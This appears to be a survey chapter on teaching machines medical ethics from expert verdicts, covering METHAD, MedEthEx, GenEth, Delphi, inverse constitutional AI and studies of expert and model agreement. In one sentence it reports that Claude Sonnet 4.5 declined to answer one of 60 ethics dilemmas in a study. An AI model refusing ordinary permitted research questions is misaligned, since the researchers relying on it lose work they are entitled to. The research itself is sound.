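Meier and colleagues looked for the considerations that usually come up in clinical ethics committees, the hospital groups that advise on difficult cases. They turned these into questions that medical staff can answer together with the patient.

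For beneficence, the user enters how much the treatment could lengthen the patient's life or improve its quality, and how likely each effect is. METHAD also requires the likely outcome without the treatment, because an extra month matters more to some patients than to others. Patients who can state a preference between a longer life and a better one mark it on a slider. To measure quality of life, staff choose a questionnaire that suits the illness and enter the score. This is better than guessing, because outsiders often underestimate how good life is for people with disabilities.

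The questions for nonmaleficence cover possible losses in length and quality of life, the odds of each, and how much risk the patient is willing to take. These questions are closer than MedEthEx's coding to Ross's duty not to injure people.

For autonomy, the user rates the patient's capacity to decide as full, moderate, marginal or absent, and enters whether the patient is an adult. The team described the two middle levels as experimental because hospitals normally treat capacity as a yes-or-no matter. If capacity is impaired, METHAD also considers any advance directive, a document setting out the patient's wishes for such a situation, and how well it fits the present decision. Failing that, it uses the view of someone who decides on the patient's behalf, and how well that person knows the patient's wishes. If nobody knows the patient's wishes, the recommendation should depend only on beneficence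 and nonmaleficence.

METHAD leaves out justice, as MedEthEx did. Meier and colleagues explained that theories of fair distribution conflict and health systems follow different ones, so any choice would build a political assumption into the program. The user has to decide whether a treatment costs too much.

### Training and testing on 69 cases

The team considered court judgments, public surveys and ethics committees as sources of verdicts. They chose to imitate ethics committees because court judgments depend partly on legal considerations that are irrelevant to ethics, and a public survey cannot convey the detail of a clinical case. To reduce the influence of local habits, they took cases from published casebooks instead of their own hospital's records. Many of the books suggested a solution. Where a book did not, the team's ethicists entered the decision they thought a committee would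 most likely reach as the training verdict.

The ethicists helped to choose the nodes and arrows, and a genetic algorithm set the weights. Such an algorithm starts with many random sets of weights and keeps those whose recommendations come closest to the verdicts. It combines these into new sets, makes occasional random changes, and repeats until the results stop improving. The team also added copies of the cases with a single value changed, so that the weights would reflect which features affect the verdict.

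Meier and colleagues had only 69 cases, so they could not set aside a large test set. They trained on two thirds of the cases and tested on the rest, using three different splits and ten trained maps for each split. Counting a score of 0.5 or more as a recommendation to treat, METHAD agreed with the ethicists in 92% of the training cases and 75% of the test cases. Its scores differed from the ethicists' by 0.11 on average in training and 0.23 in testing. These two measures can diverge, since a METHAD score of 0.45 counts as a mistake if the ethicists gave 0.6, but 0.55 counts as agreement even if they gave 1.

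So by the ethicists' standard, METHAD gave the wrong answer in about one in four unfamiliar cases. The team found this promising for such a small dataset and thought a more reliable version would need hundreds of new cases.

METHAD performed worst on cases in which competent adults refuse a highly beneficial treatment, such as Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse a blood transfusion. Most ethicists think doctors must respect such a refusal even if the patient will die. *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (Mugu, Carr and colleagues, 2025) also describes autonomy as the principle that often takes precedence when the four principles conflict. But METHAD's scores for treating these patients against their will were consistently 0.3 to 0.6 above the ethicists' scores. Many training cases paired a large medical gain and few side effects with a strong recommendation to treat, and the map did not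 easily learn that autonomy can override such a gain.

The team reduced the error by adding more cases in which autonomy is the deciding factor. In an example on the project's website, a competent patient refuses treatment. The recommendation to treat first rises sharply because of the medical benefit, then falls once the refusal takes effect, and METHAD finally advises against treatment.

The antibiotic case alone was enough for MedEthEx to learn that such refusals should be respected. METHAD needed extra cases, and someone had to notice the fault before adding them. The ethicists could notice it because they already knew how to treat these patients. They would be less likely to notice a similar fault in cases where they had no firm view.

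Meier and colleagues acknowledged other weaknesses. METHAD may leave out a feature that matters in an unusual case, and its reasoning is harder to follow than a good discussion among ethicists. It can only advise on whether to give or continue a treatment, which excludes many of the problems people bring to ethics committees. They did not intend it for unsupervised use, and suggested teaching and informal advice as early uses.

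### What clinical ethicists replied

METHAD prompted more than twenty published commentaries. In *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022) accepted that it could make decisions more transparent, because committee members who disagree with the weight it gives to beneficence have to explain why. But Demaree-Cotton et al. doubted that it could make decisions more accurate. A program that detects lung cancer can outperform radiologists because later tests show which early scans they misread. METHAD has no later test to correct it and is judged by its agreement with the people it is supposed to advise, so it can at best match them.

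Demaree-Cotton and colleagues noted that training on many committees could average out the faults of each one. For example, if three committees each decide correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. However, averaging cannot remove a mistake that all the committees share.

Demaree-Cotton and colleagues also thought that METHAD's training cases were too easy. It is fairly clear that doctors should perform painful emergency surgery on an unconscious adult if it is very likely to save the patient's life. It is much less clear whether a child should endure three months of painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable quality of life, the kind of question raised by the case of the British infant Charlie Gard. The trade-off that is acceptable in the surgery case may be wrong for the child, which is part of why the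 child's case is difficult. They suggested that METHAD could instead show which weights lead to which decision, so that people who disagree can see why.

Coin and Dubljević (2022) objected in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements* that METHAD's inputs are subjective, so different users could enter different numbers for the same patient and get different advice. They also argued that METHAD is biased towards treatment. Its scale has no neutral zone, and its questions count good and bad outcomes twice while leaving out fairness. The scores for competent patients' refusals of treatment are consistent with this bias, but they don't show which part of the design caused the error. METHAD does display its score, so users can see when a case is close to the cutoff.

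Coin and Dubljević's own model rates the agent, the deed and the consequences separately, and assigns a zero where information is missing. At first, they would let a machine act only when all three ratings agree. This is cautious, but those are the cases where advice is least useful.

The omission of justice drew the sharpest criticism. Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Justice*, called any proposal of this kind unethical if it disregards justice, because unequal access to care already shapes the decisions a program would help to make. They wanted the patients and communities affected by a program to help supply its training data. They offered as a better model a system that helps committees decide who may use genetic data. It applies the same standard terms to every request, so applicants can predict the answer and appeal against it. But people wrote those permissions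 in advance, whereas METHAD has to weigh principles that nobody has ranked. Meier and colleagues left out distributive justice, though they had discussed procedural justice, the fairness of the way a decision is made, at some length.

Other critics questioned the project as a whole. *The AI Needed for Ethical Decision Making Does Not Exist* (2022) criticised METHAD's problem as poorly defined and questioned its sources of training data and whether its ethical framework can be programmed. Sauerbrei, Hallowell and Kerasidou called METHAD an example of "technical sweetness", meaning that its makers had built it without thinking enough about what it would be good for. In their reply to the commentaries, listed on PhilArchive, Meier and colleagues separated criticism of METHAD's design from the question of whether anyone should use such systems.

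Little of this debate concerns measured effects. *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?* systematically reviewed the arguments in 44 publications, only one of which was based on empirical research.

### Delphi and the move to ordinary language

Demaree-Cotton and colleagues proposed using very large samples of ordinary people's judgements about simple cases as another source of verdicts. A program could learn from these judgements how people respond to intentions, harms and relationships, then apply the pattern to complicated cases that overload human attention.

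The Allen Institute for AI had already tried something similar for everyday life instead of medicine with Delphi, a program released in October 2021. A user could type in any situation and receive a short verdict such as "it's okay" or "it's wrong". In Carnegie Council's *Any Progress in Building Moral Machines with Colin Allen*, the philosopher Colin Allen explains that Delphi's makers hoped to get more suitable verdicts by using data that included answers from people and was narrower and cleaner than the data behind general language models of the time.

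The results soon attracted ridicule. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children as reasonable and $15 million as okay, but $15 billion as wasteful. Visitors also found it fairly easy to get racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts. A rule with a spending limit between $15 million and $15 billion would fit the answers about presents. If someone had written that rule down, anyone could have seen that the limit was absurd and changed it.

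Delphi showed how much easier ordinary language makes the method. A user of METHAD has to translate a patient's story into 20 values. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, can take the story as written, so nobody has to decide beforehand which features matter. It can often judge without any training on the cases in question, because it has already learned patterns of judgement from its text and from later human feedback. The disadvantage is that users can't see which features it relies on, whereas METHAD shows them as named nodes.

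A principle can also be an ordinary sentence. In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to judge answers used to train a model. The method can also be reversed to derive principles from judgements.

### Recovering a constitution from verdicts

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start with pairs of texts and a record of which text in each pair people preferred. They look for a short list of principles that would let a language model reproduce those preferences. In symbols, they want the constitution *c* that maximises

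agreement(*p*ₒ, *p*_M(*c*)), with at most *n* principles in *c*.

Here *p*ₒ stands for the original preferences, and *p*_M(*c*) for those the language model M gives when it follows *c*. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which they match. Agreement depends on M, so the best constitution for one model may not be the best for another.

The algorithm has five steps:

1. A language model receives each pair with its verdict and proposes several principles that might explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
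2. The program groups principles with similar meanings.
3. It picks one principle at random from each group.
4. For every pair, a language model applies each remaining principle separately. The principle can favour the first text, favour the second or be irrelevant. The program counts how often each principle matches the original verdict and how often it contradicts it.
5. The program discards principles that do not help and those that apply to less than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the others by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top *n*.

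The four MedEthEx training cases can illustrate what steps 4 and 5 do to ethical principles. Suppose the earlier steps have produced the four candidates below and that the model's votes agree with the ethicist's coding.

| Candidate principle | Antibiotic (accept) | Virus (accept) | Chemotherapy (try again) | Facial growth (try again) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the patient's decision | Correct | Correct | Incorrect | Incorrect | 0 |
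| Prevent harm | Incorrect | Irrelevant | Correct | Irrelevant | 0 |
| Accept a fully autonomous refusal | Correct | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | +1 |
| Try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and the patient would lose a lot | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Correct | Correct | +2 |

A constitution limited to two principles would contain the last two and omit respect for the patient's decision and the prevention of harm, although those are the duties in conflict. The algorithm tests each principle by itself, so a duty that others often outweigh gets a low score even if it matters in every case. The method therefore favours principles that include the outcome of a conflict, rather than prima facie duties like Ross's.

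Neither of the two principles in the example covers the patient with the virus, so the model applying the constitution has to decide his case in some other way. It also has to judge whether a few months of life count as "a lot". MedEthEx settles both matters because its rule ends with an instruction to accept the refusal in all other cases, and a person has already put a number on each loss.

### How well the recovered principles work

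Findeis and colleagues first tested the algorithm on invented data whose principles they knew. One set of 30 pairs followed three arbitrary preferences: cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon ice cream over raspberry. A second set favoured truthful, helpful and polite answers, and a third reversed those verdicts. The recovered constitutions often closely matched the original principles. They improved a model's agreement with the verdicts in the first and third sets, and its agreement with those in the second stayed high.

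The next test used human judgements of text from AlpacaEval. Language models already agree with most of these, so a constitution has little room to help. Findeis and colleagues therefore also reversed the verdicts, to see whether the algorithm could find principles that go against a model's tendencies. They recovered a constitution from 65 pairs and tested it on 65 new ones. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed verdicts on 27% of the new pairs without a constitution and 66% with one. With 324 pairs each for training and testing, the figures were 34% and 61%, so more data did not improve agreement.

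When the team left out the testing and filtering steps, the constitutions did no better than random choice on the reversed verdicts. This suggests that language models easily produce plausible explanations of a verdict, but that many of these explanations fail on other cases.

The algorithm can also describe how people differ. Findeis and colleagues derived one constitution from 9 verdicts by one user and another from 12 verdicts by a second user. Each improved a model's agreement with the user it came from but did not work well for the other. They also compared two groups of people born in different regions, and found that one group's constitutions favoured concise answers while the other's often favoured more detailed descriptions. Because they had so little data, they tested these constitutions on the same verdicts that had produced them. The results therefore show that the principles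 summarise those verdicts, but not that they would predict new ones.

None of these verdicts came from experts on ethics. Research on court decisions comes closer to the Andersons' aim of drawing rules from qualified judgement. In *Legal Rule Induction* (2025), a language model extracts rules from sets of similar precedents, and graduate students trained in Chinese law check them. Before the main work, three students independently marked the rules in 20 sets of cases. For explicit rules, any two students' lists shared 87% to 90% of the rules that appeared on either list. The students agreed less on implicit rules, which a court follows without stating. Judged medical cases usually come without a stated rule, so drawing a principle from them is more like finding implicit rules.

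*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026), a follow-up on inverse constitutional AI, concludes that a constitution is an incomplete decision rule. It lists the principles that matter but does not determine what to do when several apply, when they conflict or when none quite fits, so two models with the same constitution can give different verdicts. One remedy is to treat each principle as a vote and count the votes. This is transparent but does not help where the principles are vague or too narrow. A language model can fill those gaps with its own judgement and may match more of the verdicts, but some of the success is then due to the model rather than the constitution.

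Ross's list of duties also lacked a rule for deciding between duties when they conflict. The Andersons used judged cases to learn such a rule, whereas a constitution that lists principles separately can leave the model to decide between them.

### Testing language models on clinical dilemmas

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) compares language models with doctors on 50 clinical dilemmas, each of which two physicians checked independently. It estimates how much priority each doctor or model gives to the four medical principles from their choices across all the dilemmas, not from the values they profess. The estimates rely on notes recording which principles favour which option in each dilemma. Most of the models' priorities fell within the range found among the physicians.

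This is a modest result, because the physicians differed, and the wider their range, the easier it is for a model to fall inside it. Similar priorities also do not guarantee similar decisions. Two doctors could each favour autonomy over beneficence in half of the relevant dilemmas, but in opposite halves, and so disagree every time. Unlike a list of principles, however, the method estimates how the principles rank when they conflict.

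In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) tested whether models agree with each other. They wrote 60 short dilemmas, each with a yes-or-no question about a proposed action, and asked each of five models every question three times. A third of the dilemmas concerned clinical practice, and the rest technology, research or public health. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for their successors.

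| Model | "Yes" answers | Cases with the same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 90% |
| Llama-3-8B | 17% | 100% |

Only Llama-3-8B, by far the smallest of the five models, differed from the others by more than chance could easily explain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to answer one dilemma, so the comparison between models covers the other 59. On average, two models gave the same answer to 79% of these dilemmas. They would have agreed a little over half the time by chance, because "no" was the more common answer. Mitsuyama and colleagues measured agreement beyond chance using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and obtained 0.55.

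So the advice a clinician gets depends partly on which model the hospital has bought. DeepSeek-R1's answer also changed between runs in 9 of the 60 cases, even at the setting that reduces random variation. The models' self-reported confidence was still high, with medians from 0.75 to 0.95.

Mitsuyama and colleagues defined no correct answers, so their test can't show which model was right when the models disagreed. Their dilemmas are also typically only 18 words long, so they barely test the claim that real cases contain too much detail for rules. The case for fitting models instead of writing rules depends on that claim. METHAD's casebook examples test it better, but there are only 69 of them.

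### Whether a stated principle drives the verdict

A clause in MedEthEx does determine the verdict, because the program computes the verdict from it. The weights in METHAD also determine its recommendations. For example, reducing the influence of autonomy can change the recommendation for a patient who refuses treatment. But the weights don't explain why the committees that gave the training verdicts decided as they did. Their members may have relied on considerations that METHAD's map doesn't contain.

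Findeis and colleagues likewise note that the principles in recovered constitutions correlate with people's verdicts, and that several different constitutions may fit those verdicts equally well. For example, the principle of choosing the longer-winded answer matched 57% of the relevant verdicts in one large collection and 58% in another. Few people would knowingly prefer an answer because it is too long, so they may have been looking for thoroughness, which often comes with length. If so, a constitution that recommends length would reward padding in new cases.

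A written principle can still influence a model that is given it before judging. The test with reversed verdicts is good evidence, because the constitution greatly raised GPT-4o's agreement with those verdicts. But GPT-4o's answers still differed from about a third of them, and the older GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions. So how much a principle affects the answer depends on the model as well as the wording.

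Explanations that a model gives after its answer are weaker evidence. Mitsuyama and colleagues instructed each model to print its answer first and its reason last. A language model produces text in order, so the printed reason could not have influenced the printed answer, although some of the models work through a problem before they print anything. The researchers checked whether the reasons were consistent with the answers, but a reason can pass that check even if the model would have given the same answer without it.

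Demaree-Cotton and colleagues point out that people often have strong moral intuitions without knowing where they come from or how much each factor contributed. Rawls's 1951 procedure allowed for this, since it counted only verdicts that judges had reached without consciously applying a principle.

A hospital that relies on a written constitution to control its adviser needs to know that the principles affect the advice, not just describe it. The hospital could change one principle at a time and check that the advice changes in the cases that principle covers and in no others. Findeis and colleagues reversed all the verdicts at once, which shows that the constitution as a whole has an effect, but not whether each principle has the effect its wording suggests.

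## Whether experts agree enough to supply correct answers

Learned rules, precedents and fitted models all depend on verdicts from people. If competent experts give opposite answers in the same case, a program can follow only some of them, and someone has to decide which. Anderson and Anderson thought such disagreement would seldom be an obstacle. They rejected the view that ethical judgements are correct only relative to a society or an individual. They believed, as they said most ethicists do, that ethicists agree on the relevant features and the right action in many particular dilemmas.

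They did not expect ethicists to agree everywhere, but they argued that the method does not require it. They claimed that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another, so ethicists will probably reach a consensus in many areas where autonomous systems will work. They also claimed that machines should not be making decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree.

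The claim about machines is plausible. For example, people disagree about how much a nurse must sacrifice for her patients, but that question doesn't arise for a machine that reminds patients to take their medication. But the Andersons offered no direct evidence for the claim. One could test it by giving ethicists two versions of the same dilemma, one with a nurse and one with a robot.

Keeping machines out of contested cases is difficult. GenEth's car can only take control or leave the driver in control, so when ethicists are split, someone still has to choose which it does by default. The designers also need to know which cases are contested, but MedEthEx's rule gives an answer in all 18 of its cases without indicating how many ethicists would accept it.

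### The Ethical Turing Test of 2014

In Alan Turing's original test, a machine passes if a questioner can't tell its answers from a person's. In the Andersons' version, the machine passes if a "significant number" of its choices match an ethicist's. The Andersons did not specify how many.

Five ethicists, one of whom worked on the project, answered multiple-choice questions in four domains where GenEth had learned a principle: medication reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. There were 28 questions in all, since the five ethicists gave 140 answers, though the paper's description can be read as 28 in each domain. Of the 28, 17 (about 60%) were training cases. The driving questions, for example, were the six training cases and two new ones. In one new case, the driver is slightly over the speed limit, and in the other he brakes for a bale of hay.

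| Ethicist | Answers that matched the system's |
|---|---|
| The project's own ethicist | 28 of 28 (100%) |
| Two outside ethicists | 25 of 28 each (89%) |
| Another outside ethicist | 24 of 28 (86%) |
| Another outside ethicist | 21 of 28 (75%) |
| All five | 123 of 140 (88%) |
| The four outside ethicists only | 95 of 112 (85%) |

All five ethicists gave the same answer as the system on 17 of the 28 questions, and a majority did on each of the other 11. Anderson and Anderson concluded that the five had reached a consensus on all 28.

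The figures support a weaker conclusion. The 17 mismatches fell on 11 questions, with at most two on any question, so five questions had one dissenter and six had two. The project's own ethicist never dissented, so on those six questions the four outside ethicists split evenly, and the project's ethicist made the majority for the system's answer. If machines should not decide cases where ethicists genuinely disagree, that split is a reason not to let them decide those six.

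Most of the disagreement concerned refused treatment. This is awkward for the method, because the team originally chose medicine partly in the belief that biomedical ethicists agree more than others do. Anderson and Anderson replied that people are less likely to want an autonomous system in such a sensitive domain, and that the consensus was clearer in the other three. The pattern fits their claim about machines, since the refused-treatment questions are about what a human health worker should do. But the domains also differ in subject matter, and comparing only four of them can't show which difference explains the pattern.

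The overall figure of 88% combines training questions, which test whether outsiders accept the verdicts from which GenEth learned its principles, with new questions, which test whether those principles extend to other cases. Interpreting it also requires knowing how often ethicists agree with each other. If each question had two possible answers, two of the outside ethicists gave the same answer about 77% of the time on average. The system matched them 85% of the time, so by this measure it did at least as well as another ethicist would.

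It also matched them exactly as often as the project's ethicist did, because the two gave identical answers. The test is therefore good evidence that GenEth reproduced one competent person's judgement, but it can't show whether that person was right.

Anderson and Anderson thought they could improve the result by rewording the questions to point more clearly to the ethical features. This might prevent misunderstandings, but it would also make the test easier, because part of an ethicist's work is to recognise which features of a story matter. If the questions identified those features, the ethicists would only have to weigh them.

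### Arguments over moral Turing tests

*Against the moral Turing test* (Arnold and Scheutz, 2016) argued that no moral Turing test is enough to evaluate an autonomous system. A system that imitates moral behaviour might deceive its judges or reach acceptable answers through poor reasoning. Judging it by imitation could also hold it to a lower standard than it can meet. The paper recommended verification instead, in which designers represent a system's norms explicitly and make its reasoning transparent so that people can check how it will behave.

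The charge of deception is weak against the Andersons' test because the ethicists did not have to guess which answers came from a machine. The charge of poor reasoning is more serious. GenEth's reminder system notifies an overseer about any silent patient, whereas an ethicist might do so only because the patient needs the medicine. The test would not reveal this difference in reasoning because their answers would match.

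GenEth's readable clauses are well suited to verification, but verification can only establish that a system follows its norms. The Andersons' method relies on expert verdicts to determine whether those are the right norms.

Gerdes and Øhrstrøm (2015) defended a moral Turing test in *Issues in robot ethics*. They acknowledged that Aristotle distinguished being good from merely acting well, and that Kant thought a person's reasons matter. But they argued that we can judge both people and robots only by their performance. For example, we call someone generous because of how she behaves. This argument is stronger for a system whose workings nobody can interpret than for GenEth, whose reasons we can inspect.

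Gerdes and Øhrstrøm also discuss a comparative test, proposed by Colin Allen and colleagues in 2000, to establish which of two agents behaves more morally across a range of situations. A machine could then do better than people instead of just matching them, which partly answers the worry about low standards. But the judges would still need to know which behaviour is better. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm limited their own proposal to restricted domains because they thought one could always find special cases outside a system's domain in which it fails.

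### How far clinical ethicists agree

*A multi-facility comparative study of agreement contents on ethical issues* (Shimizu, Higa and colleagues, 2024) compared the conclusions that ethics consultations at 12 experienced Japanese hospitals reached on the same two simulated cases. Many hospitals emphasised building a relationship with the patient and family, finding out what the patient wanted or would have wanted, and then discussing the best course of action. The researchers found "a certain degree of similarity" but also differences in detail.

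Much of this agreement is about how to proceed. MedEthEx needs a verdict on which of two actions to take, after someone has established what the patient wants and how autonomous the decision is. Two hospitals could agree that staff should explore the patient's wishes, yet disagree about what staff should do once they know those wishes.

An earlier study, *Clinical Ethics Consultation* (Nagao, Aulisio and colleagues, 2008), found a similar gap when it presented a case of Alzheimer's disease to a physician and an ethicist each from the United States and Japan. Experts from both countries aimed for consensus and seemed to see their role as helping others reach it, but their assessments and recommendations differed. With only four participants, the study can't establish how common such differences are.

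Nagao, Kadooka and Asai (2014), in *Comparison of ethical judgments exhibited by clients and ethics consultants in Japan*, used real cases instead. They examined the requests and responses in all 60 consultations reviewed across Japan over five years, looking for differences in reasoning between the clinicians who asked for advice and the consultants who gave it. Such records contain two judgements of each case, but the two are not independent, because the consultants were responding to the clinicians' request.

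Some disagreements extend across the whole profession. In an article by the journalist Stacey Kusterbeck, a researcher named Turner describes a study of the references ethicists cite. Two of the most frequently cited were statements by professional societies that define potentially inappropriate treatment differently. Ethicists can therefore cite respected authorities for opposite recommendations on whether to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment, which is the kind of decision METHAD advises on.

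Research ethics committees offer a better model for measuring agreement, although they judge proposed studies and not the care of individual patients. England's Health Research Authority coordinates 67 of them and sometimes has several review the same project. Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, compared the minutes from two such exercises. They proposed a consistency score, the ratio of the top themes to all the themes the committees raised. The score measures whether committees notice the same issues but not whether they reach the same decision, since two committees can both worry about consent and only one approve the study.

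A committee may also behave differently when it knows someone is comparing it with others. For *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, researchers submitted an identical application to several English committees through the usual system, and the members did not know about the other submissions. The researchers chose committees that did not share a coordinator and standardised their own replies to the committees' questions. A study of clinical ethicists could use the same precautions.

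### Whether people repeat their own answers

Two experts might disagree because they hold different moral views, or because at least one of them would answer differently on another day. Research on kidney allocation helps separate these explanations, although its participants were members of the public. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney.

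The larger of their two experiments had 52 participants in its final analysis. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, and participants could complete up to ten sessions in two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the repeats harder to recognise.

Three of the repeated pairs were easy. On each, at least 99% of all answers favoured the same patient, and participants gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. The other three pairs were controversial. In one of them, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years for a kidney. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependants and had waited three years. The answers split 53% to 47%, and participants gave their usual answer 86% of the time. Someone who chooses the same patient 86% of the time will give matching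 answers on two random occasions only about 76% of the time.

Participants took longer when they departed from their usual answer in this pair (13.7 seconds on average) than when they gave it (9.1 seconds), so haste does not seem to explain the changes. They were least consistent when their other choices implied that they gave the two patients almost equal priority.

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each participant's answers from each session, then compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. A model trained on so few answers is imperfect, so they created a baseline from invented answers that followed a fixed list of priorities without error. These are the average results for random forests, models that combine many decision trees:

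| Models compared | Same prediction |
|---|---|
| Two sessions of invented answers from one fixed rule | 89% |
| Two sessions with the same person | 80% |
| Two different people | 73% |

Even for a perfectly consistent rule, the models agreed on only 89% of pairs, so much of the disagreement between sessions comes from the small amount of data. Agreement between sessions was 9 points lower for real people, and comparing different people lowered it by only another 7 points. That 7-point gap probably understates how much people differ, because the models compared across people used all of each person's sessions and should therefore be more accurate.

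In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with 404 participants, who each completed at least three sessions. On average, participants changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Some also changed how much weight they gave to the patients' features. Individual models' error rates were 16 percentage points higher for participants who were unstable in both respects than for those who were stable in both.

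Not every change is a mistake. Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have become tired, which would make their earlier answers better evidence of their views, or they may have worked out what they thought was important, which would make their later answers better evidence. Keswani and colleagues concluded that researchers can't settle this from people's choices alone and also need to know their reasons. Ethicists may be more consistent than the public, but a single verdict from an ethicist on a hard case doesn't show that.

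### Whether the same verdict rests on the same reasons

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public to learn how people reach such decisions. Half used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum does not capture. Some cared whether a patient had any dependants but not how many. Others knew that patients on dialysis live for 5 to 10 years on average, so they counted time on the waiting list only once it reached that range.

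The difference between waiting four years and six matters to these people, but the difference between one and three does not. A fixed weight per year treats the two differences alike. A GenEth clause compares only differentials, so it would do the same unless whoever codes the cases builds the threshold into the scores.

The interviews also show that people can agree on a verdict while disagreeing about the principle behind it. Some participants counted heavy drinking against a patient because it might damage the new kidney. Others thought that patients should be held responsible for their past choices. Both groups might choose a non-drinker over a drinker. But if the drinker had been successfully treated for addiction, the first group would have little reason to object, while the second might still count his past drinking against him.

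Four of the 20 interviewees changed an opinion during the interview, and six expressed uncertainty about their decisions, with some saying that more information might change their minds. A training set that records only final choices omits these changes and doubts, but it may still be enough for prediction. The random forests that Boerstler and colleagues trained for each participant predicted about 90% of choices correctly on average, so a model can predict most of a person's choices without representing the reasons behind them.

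### Three meanings of "correct"

When researchers call a verdict correct, they may mean that experts agree on it, that it is well reasoned, or that it is true. Experts can agree on a verdict that is badly reasoned or false, and careful reasoners can disagree. For example, when medicine was more paternalistic, a panel of doctors might have agreed to keep pressing the patient who refused an antibiotic on religious grounds. Most ethicists now would accept his refusal, and if they are right, the doctors would have agreed on the wrong verdict.

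Agreement can be evidence of truth if people reach their verdicts independently. It is weaker evidence if ethicists agree only because they all learned the same four principles from the same textbook. Someone who doubts that there are ethical truths can still use agreed verdicts, but the program's answers are then predictions of what certain experts would say.

The three approaches to learning from cases require different things from experts, and the Andersons' approach requires the most. Its rule has to fit every training verdict, so one mistaken verdict can change a clause, and the other verdicts do not average the mistake out. The experts also have to agree on the features and scores. Because the Andersons hoped to discover ethical principles, agreement is useful to them mainly as a sign that the verdicts are true.

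Precedents require less agreement about verdicts. In Horty's model, a later decision-maker who accepts an earlier decision's authority can be bound by it even if she thinks it was wrong. But the experts also have to settle on a reason for each verdict, and the members of the research commission that impressed Jonsen and Toulmin disagreed about reasons.

A fitted model can tolerate some mistaken verdicts if it has many cases and the mistakes are independent, but METHAD did not have many cases. Unstable verdicts also limit how accurate any model can appear. If an expert chooses one option in a hard case 86% of the time, even a model that always predicts the expert's usual choice will match only 86% of the answers to that case.

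### A study that would measure agreement

None of these studies shows in how many domains experts agree enough for the method to work. Showing that would take far more than four outside ethicists. If a fifth of all ethicists reject a verdict, four chosen at random would still all accept it about 41% of the time, whereas 20 would all accept it only about 1% of the time.

The ethicists should come from several countries and schools of thought and have no part in building the system. The researchers should draw cases at random from those that arise in each domain, because people who design a rule tend to think of cases that suit it. Each ethicist would judge the cases alone, name the relevant features, score them and give a reason. The ethicists should be allowed to answer "I don't know", as Rawls's judges were. The researchers should present some cases again a few weeks later in a different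 form, to measure how often the ethicists repeat their answers.

The ethicists could then discuss the cases they disagree on and vote again. If most of the disagreement disappears, it probably came from misunderstandings or overlooked facts, and a program could learn from the revised verdicts. If it remains, the domain may need an adviser that leaves contested cases to its user. Half of the ethicists could also judge a version with a human agent and the other half a version with a machine, to test the Andersons' claim that we agree more about how machines should act.

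Before collecting answers, the researchers would have to decide how much agreement is enough, for example 90% of ethicists on 90% of cases. They should also report separately on cases in which duties conflict. In one of the easy kidney pairs, the patient almost everyone chose would gain more years of life, had a dependant, could work more hours and was less obese, and both had waited equally long. Agreement on such a case gives a program almost no information about which consideration should prevail when they conflict.

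## Whether a few cases fix a rule that holds for new ones

Even if experts agree on every training case, their verdicts may not determine what a machine should do in a new one. Many rules can fit the same verdicts but give different answers on new cases, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. The rule a program learns depends partly on its built-in tendency to favor some rules over others, which machine-learning researchers call its inductive bias.

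In MedEthEx, the four training verdicts leave 14 of the 18 refused-treatment cases unjudged. The answer to each of the 14 could be "accept" or "try again", so 2¹⁴, or 16,384, complete sets of answers agree with the training verdicts. For any one unjudged case, half of these sets give "accept" and half give "try again". A program with no preference among the sets would therefore learn nothing from the training verdicts about how to judge a new case.

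### Two preferences built into MedEthEx

The form of the clauses does most of the work. A clause sets only minimums, so if an action is preferable in a training case, it is also preferable in any case where it does at least as well on every duty. Anderson and colleagues call this a commonsense inference. It settles 12 of the 14 unjudged cases:

- Eight are fully autonomous refusals with less at stake than in the antibiotic case. If the health worker should accept that refusal, she should accept these too.
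- One is a refusal that is not fully autonomous, of a treatment that would do nothing for the patient. The case for accepting it is stronger than in the virus case.
- Three are refusals that are not fully autonomous, with at least as much harm and benefit at stake as in the chemotherapy case. The health worker should try again.

The other two are the harm-only cases, in which a refusal is not fully autonomous and there is some or severe harm at stake but no benefit. One is the case of the patient who fears tablets. In all four training cases, the benefit at stake is at least as great as the harm, so none shows how much harm counts by itself.

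Only three of the 16,384 sets of answers are consistent with the commonsense inference. All three accept every fully autonomous refusal and differ only in the harm-only cases.

| When to try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous | Some harm, no benefit | Severe harm, no benefit |
|---|---|---|
| MedEthEx's rule: any harm or a great benefit is at stake | Try again | Try again |
| Adding-up rule: the levels of harm and benefit add up to at least 2 | Accept | Try again |
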